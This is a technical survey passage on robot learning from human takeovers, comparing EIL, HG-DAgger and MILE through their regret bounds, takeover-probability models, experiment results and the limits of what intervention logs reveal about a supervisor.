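To deal with covariate shift, Spencer and colleagues follow DAgger's analysis and treat training as a repeated game. In round $i$, the learner drives with parameters $\theta_i$, and the loss function $\ell_i$ is the average loss over the pairs that arise in that drive. The learner then picks the parameters with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader.

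Two quantities describe how the game went. The first, $\epsilon_N$, is the average loss over $N$ rounds of the best single set of parameters, chosen with hindsight. The other is the average regret, written here as $\rho_N$, which measures how much worse the actual sequence of learners did:

$$\rho_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\theta_i) - \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\theta)$$

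By the theorem, at least one of the $N$ learners has an expected loss of at most $\epsilon_N + \rho_N$ on the states it visits itself. This is because the best learner does at least as well as the average, and the average loss is $\epsilon_N + \rho_N$ by the definition of regret. If the best fixed parameters have an average loss of 0.05 and the regret is 0.02, some learner has a loss of 0.07 or less. With a no-regret strategy, $\rho_N$ shrinks to zero as the rounds continue, so the bound in this example approaches 0.05.

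The theorem bounds the loss, which measures disagreement with the labels, but does not bound the task reward. A car that crawls along the corridor can have zero loss if the supervisor tolerates crawling. The theorem also does not guarantee that $\epsilon_N$ is small. If a supervisor takes over in one state and lets the car continue in an almost identical one, there may be no parameters that fit both, in which case further rounds will not help.

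Because the total loss is a sum, the same argument applies to its parts, which gives three corollaries:

- With the bounds loss alone, a learner can become nearly as good at staying in $G$ as its score function allows. The supervisor need not be able to drive. An emergency stop button provides enough information.
- With the intervention loss alone, as in HG-DAgger, a learner can become nearly as good at copying recoveries as its score function allows. It may still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them.
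- With both losses, the guarantee applies to their weighted sum.

The proof relies on conditions that a practical system may not meet. The losses must be convex in the parameters, which means they are roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. One of the bounds losses rises with the score and the other falls with it, so both are sure to be convex only if the score is linear in its parameters. Spencer and colleagues used linear scores in their experiments and note that the same updates also work with neural networks, but the proof does not cover networks. They give a regret of roughly $1/N$ for strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere. Hinge losses have flat and straight parts, so they are not strongly convex without an added term, such as a penalty on large parameters.

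All three hinge losses are zero if a learner gives every state-action pair a score of exactly $B$, even though such scores cannot distinguish one action from another. The original constraints exclude this solution because they require a bad pair to score strictly above $B$, but the hinge losses also allow a score equal to $B$. With $B = 0$ and a linear score, setting every parameter to zero gives this solution, and a penalty on large parameters favours it too. A common remedy is to require good and bad pairs to score some distance on either side of the threshold, but the published losses include no such gap. The learners improved in the experiments, so training evidently did not end at this solution, but a low hinge loss alone does not show that a learner has found the border of $G$.

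### Perfect imitation that still leads to takeovers

To show how badly the intervention loss can do on its own, Spencer and colleagues built a task with two decisions. The learner starts in state $s_0$ and can go left or right. Going left leads to $s_1$, which is outside the good-enough region, so the supervisor takes over there and goes left again. Going right at $s_0$ avoids $s_1$. There are four possible policies, and each bad state or wrongly copied action carries a penalty of 1.

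| Choice at $s_0$ | Choice at $s_1$ | Bounds loss | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger uses only the intervention loss, which is zero for three of the policies. One of these goes left at $s_0$ and left again at $s_1$. It copies the supervisor's recovery perfectly but triggers a takeover on every run. More takeover data would not help, because every recording of the supervisor begins at $s_1$, after the choice that led there. EIL adds the bounds loss, which is 2 for both policies that start by going left, so the policy it learns starts by going right.

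In the last row of the table, the learner goes right at both states. That is the wrong choice at $s_1$, but the learner's loss is zero under both methods because it never gets there. EIL's guarantee covers only the states that the learner visits, so if a gust of wind pushed this learner into $s_1$, it would choose wrongly.

The example is a weaker objection to HG-DAgger as Kelly and colleagues designed it, because training begins with complete demonstrations. A single demonstration from $s_0$ would be enough to show that the supervisor goes right. The weakness remains in larger tasks, where a few demonstrations cannot cover every situation in which a mistake might begin.

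### A simulated car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL in 2020 on a one-tenth-scale car and in a simulation of it. The car had to follow a rough route around a rectangular track without hitting anything, although the route sometimes passed through obstacles. At each step the car chose from 64 planned paths. The learner scored each path with a weighted sum of four features plus a constant. The features were whether the path crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how far it stayed from the nearest obstacle and how far it strayed from the route. Since the constant does not affect which path scores lowest, the learner had to find only four weights to choose among paths. This helps explain how it could avoid collisions after a few hundred steps of expert control, or about a minute.

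The experiments compared EIL with behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger, training the car separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. Each method started from the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration. In each round, the car drove 50 to 70 steps from roughly the same place, then the algorithm updated the weights.

In the simulation, the supervisor was a program that applied the threshold $B_E$ to its own score, which used the same features with hand-tuned weights. Spencer and colleagues used this score to measure how much worse the learner's choices were, on average, than the supervisor's on a fixed set of states.

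EIL did best on both sections of track, whether measured by total steps driven or only by those the expert supplied. HG-DAgger matched DAgger on total steps and needed fewer from the expert. Unexpectedly, the hallway was harder than the corner, because most of its states are alike and the learner took longer to encounter the ones that mattered.

This comparison favors EIL because the simulated supervisor follows an absolute threshold exactly, as the algorithm assumes, and the learner can represent the supervisor's score perfectly. It is still good evidence that the learner's own steps contain useful information under these conditions, since EIL and HG-DAgger differ mainly in whether they use those steps.

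### Strict and lax supervisors

Because the supervisor was simulated, Spencer and colleagues could also vary its strictness precisely. They trained learners under supervisors with $B_E$ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared the learners after 200 time steps. Supervisors with thresholds in the middle of the range produced the best learners.

A supervisor with a very low threshold takes over almost immediately and does most of the driving. The learner then makes few mistakes and reaches few of the states it needs to learn about. If the threshold were low enough, the supervisor would never hand back control, and EIL would become behavioural cloning. A supervisor with a very high threshold almost never takes over, so the learner receives hardly any corrections or examples, and the algorithm labels nearly everything the learner does as good enough.

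The measure of success compares the learner's choices with the best ones under the supervisor's score, not with the standard the supervisor enforced. A learner can therefore satisfy a lax supervisor completely, which is EIL's goal, and still do poorly on this measure. The result shows that moderate strictness helps a learner approach the supervisor's own driving. The experiment did not test whether it also helps a learner reach a given supervisor's idea of good enough.

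The best threshold value does not transfer to other tasks, because a threshold of 0 was moderate only on the scale of these hand-tuned weights. Spencer and colleagues advise supervisors who can be patient to intervene less.

### The physical car

On the physical car, a human expert supervised the right turn and was instructed to take over as consistently as possible, based on impending collisions and jerky steering. Since a person does not steer by choosing from a library of 64 planned paths, the algorithm matched each stretch of human driving to the closest path in the library.

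The table shows the number of steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and two measures of how it drove after 24 rounds. Jerkiness measures how fast the steering angle changes, so a lower value means smoother steering.

| Method | Expert steps | All steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
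| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

In the physical test, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer expert steps than EIL and half as many total steps (8 rounds of 70 steps, against 16 rounds for EIL). It also kept slightly further from obstacles. In simulation, EIL had needed the fewest expert steps and the fewest total steps.

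EIL's advantage on the physical car was smoothness. Its jerkiness was 38% lower than HG-DAgger's and close to the human driver's, whereas the car trained with HG-DAgger weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's data, which consist largely of sudden swerves away from walls. EIL's data also include the long stretches of smooth driving that the supervisor did not interrupt. This explanation is plausible and fits the supervisor's instructions. Jerky steering was one reason to take over, so a stretch without a takeover was a sign that the steering was smooth enough.

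However, smoothness alone is a poor measure of good driving. The car trained by behavioural cloning drove the most smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions.

In 2020, Spencer and colleagues concluded from these figures that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. In the longer account, they present the same figures as a clear boost from using the learner's own steps. The earlier wording fits better because EIL was slower to reach safe driving. The evidence is also thin. It comes from one corner and one carefully instructed supervisor, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

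### An inconsistent supervisor

After the first experiments, Spencer and colleagues planned a user study to find out what happens when supervisors are less consistent. The longer account instead contains a simulation in which the learner drove in CarRacing, a top-down video game. They simplified the game so that the car had a low constant acceleration and no brakes, and the learner could only steer left, steer right or go straight. The supervisor was a small neural network that had learned action values by playing the game. It decided when to take over and chose the corrective actions.

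This network often gave very different scores to states that looked similar, so EIL labelled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger still learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues conclude that inconsistency or poor driving by the supervisor limits what the learner can achieve. They consider the network a good indication of how a novice might affect training.

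The experiment does not separate inconsistency from poor driving, because the same network produced both and was not compared with a more consistent one. HG-DAgger also reached a ceiling, even though it does not use the labels for the learner's own steps, so wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. Erratic takeovers also affect which states the supervisor gets to demonstrate, which limits both methods.

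Ordinary drivers seem unlikely to intervene as consistently as EIL requires. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, decided against using EIL and similar algorithms for this reason. They cite earlier research in which drivers regularly corrected an assisted car in a few curves on their commute but not in similar ones. The supervisor of Spencer and colleagues' physical car, by contrast, had practised taking over at about the same level of danger wherever the car was.

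Schwager and colleagues kept EIL's idea that the steps just before a takeover are bad. They built a cruise control that adjusts its speed to a driver's corrections. It applies each correction to the stretch of road just before the point where the driver pressed the pedal, going back up to three seconds of travel. It learns a speed for each place on a route, so a driver can take similar curves at different speeds. In a driving simulator, 43 people were significantly more satisfied with it than with standard cruise control, and intervened significantly less often.

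### Takeovers that come late

Fifteen steps were enough when the supervisor was alert and the car planned 15 steps ahead. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested EIL with later takeovers. People supervised simulated cars on a motorway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. As each learner improved, Zhu and colleagues asked the supervisors to tolerate larger errors before stepping in, to imitate growing trust. Supervisors also sometimes stepped in late without being asked to, because they did not react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. A program supervised a simulated walking figure that people would find too hard to control.

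| Task | Measure | EIL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Distance travelled | 130 | 510 |
| Motorway | Runs ending in a crash or off the road | 100% | 85% |
| Roundabout | Task completed | 61% | 61% |
| Intersection | Task completed | 48% | 52% |
| Walking figure | Total reward | 2,433 | 3,344 |

EIL performed about as well as HG-DAgger at the roundabout and the intersection, but much worse on the motorway and with the walking figure. So poor labelling can make EIL worse than HG-DAgger, because EIL can learn to repeat the mistake that led to a late takeover, while HG-DAgger discards the steps before it. On the motorway, EIL's cars drove faster than those trained with any other method in the main comparison, and none completed a run safely. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to labels that made dangerous driving look acceptable.

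Lengthening the bad stretch did not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues tried marking 5 or 30 steps before each takeover. Marking all 30 as bad worked poorly, as did treating every step outside the marked stretch as good. They concluded that a 30-step stretch mixes harmless and harmful steps, which a single label cannot separate. The version of EIL in the table labels steps as good only if they lie outside the 30-step stretch.

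Their own algorithm obtains the missing information from the supervisor, who rates each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that was already unavoidable. The algorithm then compares whole stretches of driving instead of labelling single steps. If a tolerant supervisor took over during one stretch and an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let another pass, the first must have the higher total cost. This tells the learner which stretches were worse, but not which step was at fault. On the motorway, its cars travelled 928 units, and 34% of the runs ended in a crash or off the road. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' ratings with the level of tolerance they had asked the supervisors to show, the distance fell to 706 units and the share of failed runs rose to 58%.

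## MILE: the takeover as a noisy choice with a cost

Unlike EIL, MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning) can represent a supervisor who sometimes lets a fault pass, because Korkmaz and Bıyık replaced the sharp limit with a takeover probability. This probability depends on the value gap and on the takeover cost $c$, which is the effort of seizing control, expressed as an amount of value. In a summary published by the University of Southern California, they count both physical and mental effort towards $c$.

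MILE gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A supervisor will probably step in, because they expect the arm to hit the jar and break it. If the jar is plastic, they are less likely to step in, because a fall would do little harm. The decision depends on what the supervisor thinks the robot will do and on how bad the result would be.

### A probability in place of a limit

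The formula comes from the probit model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the value of the action the supervisor would take, and the second is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot. The spread $\sigma$ sets how gradually the probability rises. $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution, so $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$.

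With $c = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the takeover probability is about 0.1% at a value gap of 0, 16% at 2, 50% at 3, and 84% at 4. In RLIF's model, by contrast, every gap above the margin gives the same probability.

Suppose the supervisor's own action and any robot action that misses the jar are each worth 10, hitting the glass jar is worth 0, and hitting the plastic jar is worth 8.

| Jar | Chance of a hit, as the supervisor sees it | Value gap | Takeover probability |
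|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 40% | 4 | 84% |
| Plastic | 40% | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| Glass | 10% | 1 | 2.3% |

In the last row, the supervisor leaves the robot alone because they trust it, although the jar is just as fragile as in the first row.

The same formula describes a supervisor who draws a new margin at each step from a normal distribution with mean $c$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and takes over if the gap exceeds it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually attribute such randomness to the observer's ignorance. In this view, the person chooses deliberately, but partly for reasons that the data do not contain. For example, a supervisor might take over because the gripper made an odd noise, which would look like chance in the recording.

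### The robot that the supervisor expects

A robot arm usually moves without first showing the supervisor what it will do, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor decides whether to take over before seeing the robot's action in the current state. They call the supervisor's beliefs about how likely the robot is to take each action the mental model, written $\hat\pi$. The teacher in TS2C also averages over the learner's possible actions, but it has access to the learner's real policy, while a human supervisor has only an impression of it.

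In the lane example, steering in at the edge is worth 9 to a competent driver and steering out is worth 0. Suppose the supervisor would steer in, and thinks the car will steer in with 90% probability and out with 10%. The expected value of the car's action is then 8.1, the gap is 0.9, and with $c = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$ the chance of a takeover is about 2%. If the supervisor thinks the two actions are equally likely, the gap is 4.5 and the chance is about 93%.

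Neither figure depends on what the car is about to do. A trusting supervisor may let it steer into the ditch, and a wary one may grab the wheel just as it was going to recover. EIL treats the timing of a takeover as evidence about the actions the learner took, whereas MILE treats a takeover as evidence about what the supervisor expected in that state.

### How log-probabilities replace action values

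MILE's learner receives no rewards and has no action values to put into the formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid the need for them by assuming that the supervisor chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Such a supervisor usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and picks very bad ones extremely rarely. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

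$$\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$$

The last term is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels when one action's log-probability is subtracted from another's:

$$\ln \pi_h(a_h \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) = Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a)$$

At the edge of the lane, steering in is worth 9, holding course 8.1 and steering out 0. A Boltzmann supervisor there steers in 71.1% of the time, holds course 28.9% of the time, and steers out less than once in 10,000 times. The difference between $\ln 0.711$ and $\ln 0.289$ is 0.9, the value gap between steering in and holding course.

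The takeover probability no longer needs a value function:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a_h\sim\pi_h}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[\ln\pi_h(a_h \mid s) - \ln\pi_h(a \mid s)] - c}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

The outer average is needed because a Boltzmann supervisor might take any of several actions. The supervisor's policy, their mental model and the two constants determine everything else in the formula.

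Because of the substitution, MILE can describe a supervisor who follows a gap rule but not one who follows an absolute rule. As Rawat and Rust explain, choice probabilities determine the differences between action values but not their level. If there are only two options, actions worth 30 and 28 in a skid have the same choice probabilities as actions worth 90 and 88 on an open road.

MILE also ties a supervisor's judgement to their skill, which Luo and colleagues kept separate in RLIF. It therefore does not fit a safety driver who recognises a coming collision but brakes badly. Suppose there are two actions, and a clumsy supervisor chooses the better one only 60% of the time. The log-probability gap is then 0.41. Even if this supervisor intends the better action and is certain that the robot will choose the worse one, the chance of a takeover is only about 0.5% with $c = 3$ and $\sigma =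 1$. For a supervisor who chooses correctly 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9 and a takeover is almost certain.

With continuous actions such as steering angles, the rule can resemble a distance rule. Many continuous policies are normal distributions centered on one preferred action, so the log-probability falls with the square of the distance from that action. If the standard deviation is 0.05, an action 1 unit away has a log-probability 200 lower than the preferred one. Such a policy, like EGPO's teacher, can rule out an equally good route on the other side of an obstacle, whereas a true Boltzmann supervisor would choose both sides equally often.

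### What the two losses train

MILE trains two neural networks. The policy network $\pi_\theta$ replaces $\pi_h$ in the formula and is also the policy the robot will run. The other network, $\hat\pi_\xi$, estimates the supervisor's mental model and is not needed after training.

For tasks with continuous actions, the intervention loss compares predicted takeovers with recorded ones. Let $\nu_i$ be 1 if the supervisor was in control at step $i$ and 0 if not, and let $\hat\nu_i$ be the predicted probability. Over $N$ steps,

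$$J_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[\nu_i \ln\hat\nu_i + (1-\nu_i)\ln(1-\hat\nu_i)\big]$$

If the model predicts a 16% chance of a takeover, a step without one adds 0.17 to the sum in $J_1$ and a step with one adds 1.84. The policy loss covers only the $M$ steps at which the supervisor acted:

$$J_2 = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,\nu_i=1}\ln\pi_\theta(a_h^i \mid s_i)$$

$J_2$ falls as the policy gives the supervisor's corrective actions a higher probability. The total loss is $\lambda J_1 + (1-\lambda)J_2$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the experiments. $J_1$ trains both networks, and $J_2$ trains only the policy. Training on $J_2$ alone would amount to imitating the corrections, much as HG-DAgger does. For tasks with a few discrete actions, a single loss replaces both terms by treating "no takeover" as one more action for the model to predict.

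The non-intervened steps influence the policy through $J_1$. When the supervisor does not intervene, training pushes the predicted takeover probability down. It can do this by making the policy favour the actions the mental model expects more strongly, or by changing the mental model to expect actions the policy already favours. Neither of the continuous losses includes the action the robot took. IWR and Sirius, two earlier methods that use non-intervened steps, instead copy the robot's recorded actions and weight different kinds of step differently.

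The formula also treats every step as a fresh decision. It subtracts the same cost when computing the probability that the supervisor takes control and the probability that they keep it at the next step. For a person, most of the effort probably lies in picking up the controller and working out what the robot is doing. After that, keeping control for another second takes little effort.

### How soft the threshold is

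Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ and $\sigma$ by hand for each task. The last two columns below are calculated from these settings, not measured.

| Task | $c$ | $\sigma$ | Takeover probability at zero gap | Gap at which the probability reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 4.3 |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 21% | 156 |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 23% | 406 |
| Inserting a peg | 75 | 175 | 33% | 299 |
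| Inserting a block (real robot) | 70 | 100 | 24% | 198 |

In Lunar Lander, the rule is close to a sharp threshold. In the other tasks, even when the supervisor expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would, the model predicts a takeover at a fifth to a third of steps. With the drawer settings, a robot that the supervisor rates as their equal at every step has only about a 9% chance of getting through ten steps without a takeover, and an episode can last 1,000 steps.

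This rule may be too soft to count as a threshold. A larger gap always makes a takeover more likely, and the probability still passes 50% where the gap equals $c$. But for all four robot-arm tasks, the spread is larger than the cost. If the supervisor draws a new margin at each step, the margin is often negative, and they then take over even when they expect the robot to do slightly better than they would. "People are more inclined to take over when they could do better" describes these settings more accurately than "people take over when the gap exceeds $c$".

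The softness of the rule also depends on the size of the gaps. Log-probability gaps can be in the hundreds, as the example with the narrow normal distribution showed, and a spread of 75 is modest if most gaps are close to 0 or above 500. Korkmaz and Bıyık explain that log-probabilities vary in scale from task to task, so they adjusted $c$ and $\sigma$ to get smooth probabilities.

The start of training may explain part of the high figure at zero gap. On the real robot, the policy network and the mental model both start by imitating the same weak policy, so the average gap is initially close to zero. The model then predicts a takeover at roughly a quarter of all steps, regardless of state. Training has to separate the two networks so that the predictions differ from state to state. With $c = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the model would initially assign almost every recorded takeover a probability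 near zero.

The peg task's settings already give a 33% chance of takeover when the value gap is zero, which is above the 30% limit that Korkmaz and Bıyık set on takeovers in their simulations. If the simulated supervisor used the same settings, the takeover rate could stay under 30% only if the supervisor's action was often worth less, by the model's measure, than the action they expected from the robot.

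### What takeover logs cannot reveal

A log of takeovers would not be enough to measure a supervisor's patience, although the numbers in the table might look like such measurements. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identifiability for models of how people compare two stretches of behaviour. Such a model is identifiable if unlimited data generated by it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. MILE would be identifiable in the corresponding sense if an endless log of takeovers determined the value gaps, the cost, the spread and the mental model.

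The probability of a takeover does not determine the scale of the gap, $c$ and $\sigma$, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves it unchanged. A gap of 4 with a cost of 3 and a spread of 1 gives 84%, and so does a gap of 40 with a cost of 30 and a spread of 10. The supervisor's corrective actions can determine the scale, but only because MILE fixes how consistently the supervisor is assumed to act. The general Boltzmann formula that Rawat and Rust give includes a parameter for inconsistency, and MILE in effect sets it to 1. With that setting, the supervisor in the lane example prefers steering in to holding course by 2.5 to 1 at the edge, and would prefer it by about 8,100 to 1 if all the values were ten times as large. If the parameter could vary, a less consistent supervisor could have those larger values and still choose at 2.5 to 1.

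Even with a known scale, very different supervisors can produce the same log. Suppose the supervisor's action is always worth 4 more than the robot's, and $\sigma = 1$. One supervisor finds taking over laborious, at a cost of 5. Another finds it easy, at a cost of 1, but tolerates a loss of up to 4 in value. A third also finds it easy and tolerates no loss, but wrongly believes the robot will do as well as they would.

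| Supervisor | Ordinary supervision | Taking over becomes effortless | Robot shows its action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | 16% | Almost 100% | 16% |
| Lenient standard | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| Flattering mental model | 16% | 50% | 99.9% |

All three take over at 16% of the steps, so ordinary recordings would not distinguish them, however many were collected. It matters which one is at the controls because the remedy differs. A better controller would help the first, the second needs no remedy, and the third needs to know more about the robot.

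MILE cannot separate effort from leniency, because both enter the formula through $c$. The mental model is a separate network, but $J_1$ is the only loss that trains it. If someone sets $c$ too low, training can compensate by making the mental model predict better actions from the robot, up to the point where it predicts the best action every time. The trained network may then predict takeovers well without matching what the supervisor believed the robot would do.

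Korkmaz and Bıyık remove these ambiguities by assumption or by hand. They choose $c$ and $\sigma$ for each task and fix how consistently a supervisor acts for a given set of values. They also assume that the supervisor has an accurate mental model of the robot, and they start the mental-model network from recordings of the robot's initial policy. These choices are reasonable for training an algorithm, but they mean that one cannot infer a person's cost of taking over from the success of a MILE policy.

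This problem also arises outside robotics. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone does not uniquely determine what it wants and how it pursues it. Neither preferring the simplest explanation nor observing the agent in more environments solves this. Some assumption about how the agent reasons has to come from outside the data. For a supervisor, that would include assumptions about effort, attention and trust in the robot.

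Such an assumption can be well founded. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves, which they could do because they could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. Similarly, an experimenter could learn more about supervisors' mental models by giving them a task with a known score than by giving them one where the goal is also in doubt. Rawat and Rust also warn that a wrong assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. For example, someone who mistakes the third supervisor in the table for the first would wrongly expect no change when the robot starts to show its actions.

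A $c$ learned from data is no more a measurement of the supervisor's effort than one set by hand. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, adapted MILE so that one network estimates the supervisor's values and another estimates what they expect from the robot, with $c$ learned alongside them. Adding 5 to both $c$ and every output of the first network leaves every prediction the same, so the data cannot determine $c$. Wang and Fitzgerald also gave takeovers extra weight in training, because each recording contained many non-intervened steps and only one takeover. This weighting makes the model predict takeovers more often than they occur, which a lower $c$ would also do.

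### Simulated tasks and a real robot arm

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on Lunar Lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. The simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, which gives MILE an advantage. Each method began with the same weak policy and no expert demonstrations. MILE received one batch of 15 supervised episodes, or 5 in Lunar Lander, and the other methods continued until they had recorded as many takeovers as MILE had.

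MILE came first or tied for first on all four tasks. It tied with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius in Lunar Lander, and with RLIF on the peg task. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that RLIF did poorly elsewhere because it had too few samples. The results come from three training runs per method.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also trained MILE on the drawer and peg tasks in 20 rounds of one episode each. According to the paper, MILE matched the expert that supplied the takeovers within the first 10 rounds and then did better. On their project page, they instead say that MILE surpasses the initial policy assisted by expert interventions. That may be easier to beat, because a weak robot that an expert sometimes rescues can fail more often than the expert alone.

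MILE's lead is partly due to the lack of demonstrations, which HG-DAgger, for example, normally starts with. When Korkmaz and Bıyık gave the other methods up to five expert demonstrations of the drawer task, the imitation methods became competitive with MILE, although they levelled off near the expert's success rate. RLIF remained behind. MILE's advantage is therefore clearest when there is very little expert data, which is also when most of the learner's data comes from steps where the human did not intervene.

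In a test on a real robot, a person supervised an arm that had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, with very little room for error. The robot saw the scene through a webcam, and the supervisor could take over at any time with a game controller. Training consisted of six rounds of three supervised attempts. After four rounds, or 12 attempts, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods made little progress. The comparison did not include RLIF.

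Besides the 12 attempts, the robot learned from 120 trajectories that people had recorded with a virtual-reality headset. These trained its initial policy, which could not complete the task. MILE needed no further demonstrations, so the result suggests that it can improve a mediocre policy with little additional human data. The result is weaker evidence for the takeover formula, because $J_2$ trains the policy on the supervisor's corrections even if the formula misdescribes why the supervisor stepped in. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the formula's predictions separately, in a study with ten people.

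### Waiting, and misjudging the robot

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current state. A supervisor may wait to see whether the robot fails in a way it can recover from, and this decision depends on what has happened so far. In the simulated arm tasks, the networks also received the previous three time steps, but that history is too short to show that a robot has been stuck for several seconds.

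Wang and Fitzgerald found signs that the longer history matters. They used 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. For each of six models, including their adaptation of MILE, they computed how the value of the robot's behaviour changed over up to ten seconds. They then trained another network to forecast from these values the time left before the correction. Shuffling the values made the forecasts significantly worse for five of the six models, including the adaptation of MILE. The lowest average error came from a model trained on the assumption that value falls steadily until the person steps in. Every recording ended in a correction, so the study did not test forecasts of whether a person would step in.

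The other limit Korkmaz and Bıyık state is the assumption that people have an accurate mental model of the robot. They propose studying what happens when that mental model is wrong, and suggest that future work could model how the supervisor's beliefs change as they watch. Repeated training makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because the robot changes after every round and the supervisor has to notice. MILE also keeps the data from all earlier rounds and fits a single mental model to it. If a supervisor took over at a certain point in the first round but let a better robot pass the same point in the fifth, the network has to fit both decisions with one set of expectations.

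## What can be inferred when the supervisor does not take over

Supervisors who find taking over laborious can leave a robot alone as often as supervisors who tolerate mistakes. A supervisor who was looking elsewhere would also leave it alone. Any algorithm that learns from steps without an intervention therefore relies on an assumption about why the supervisor did not take over.

### Five premises and a limited conclusion

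Under the gap rule, the argument needs five premises about each non-intervened step:

1. The supervisor was watching.
2. They saw the learner's action, or correctly foresaw it.
3. They judged it by the value function that the learner should acquire.
4. They were able to take over in time, and willing to.
5. They followed a stable rule, with the same margin at this step as at any other.

If all five hold, the value gap did not exceed the margin:

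$$Q(s,a) \ge Q(s,a_h) - \delta$$

If the margin is 10, the supervisor's own action is worth 90, and the supervisor does not take over, then the learner's action is worth at least 80. It could be worth 81, or it could be worth 95, which is more than the supervisor's. The lack of a takeover therefore does not show that the learner chose the best action available or the one the supervisor would have chosen.

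The bound is also less informative because recordings do not normally contain $a_h$ for these steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık, for example, leave the supervisor's action undefined wherever the supervisor did not take over. We can infer only that the learner's action came within 10 points of an unrecorded action, which may itself have a low value if the supervisor is unskilled. Under an absolute rule, we can infer that $Q(s,a) \ge B$ regardless of the supervisor's skill.

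The second premise has two versions because a supervisor may have to decide whether to take over before the robot moves, as MILE assumes. In that case, the bound applies to the average value of the actions the supervisor expected. It covers the action the robot took only if that expectation was right.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes steps where the supervisor did not take over as aligned with human preferences. That is accurate if it means the supervisor found the robot's actions tolerable, but it goes too far if it means the supervisor preferred them to the alternatives.

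### A bound in place of a value

Statisticians call data of this kind censored. In a medical study that follows patients for five years, researchers can record only "more than five years" for those still alive at the end. Recording their survival time as exactly five years, or leaving them out, would make survival look too short. The usual solution is to calculate, for each survivor, the probability under the model of surviving more than five years. For a step where the supervisor does not take over, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the gap stayed within the margin.

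Takeover data are less informative than the medical data in two ways. The medical study records the exact date of each death, whereas a takeover shows only that the gap exceeded the margin, not by how much. The researchers also know that their study lasted five years, but nobody knows the supervisor's margin.

Given enough steps in similar states, some with takeovers and some without, a learner can find roughly where acceptable behaviour ends, but it cannot rank the acceptable actions. If it sometimes takes an action worth 81 on the open road and sometimes one worth 95, and neither leads to a takeover, it cannot tell from the recording which is better.

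A step that the supervisor did not see is missing data rather than censored data, because the lack of a takeover is no evidence of how the supervisor would have judged it. An ordinary takeover log does not show which steps the supervisor missed. An algorithm that treats every step without a takeover as a judgement therefore handles the missed steps as if the supervisor had seen them and chosen not to intervene.

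### Cases that strain the premises

If the supervisor glances away for two seconds and does not take over, the robot's actions during that time could have been anything from excellent to dangerous. Researchers mostly deal with this by requiring supervisors to stay attentive. Peng and colleagues assume that people do so throughout training, and list this assumption as a limitation of their method. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising a robot with EIL still requires alertness.

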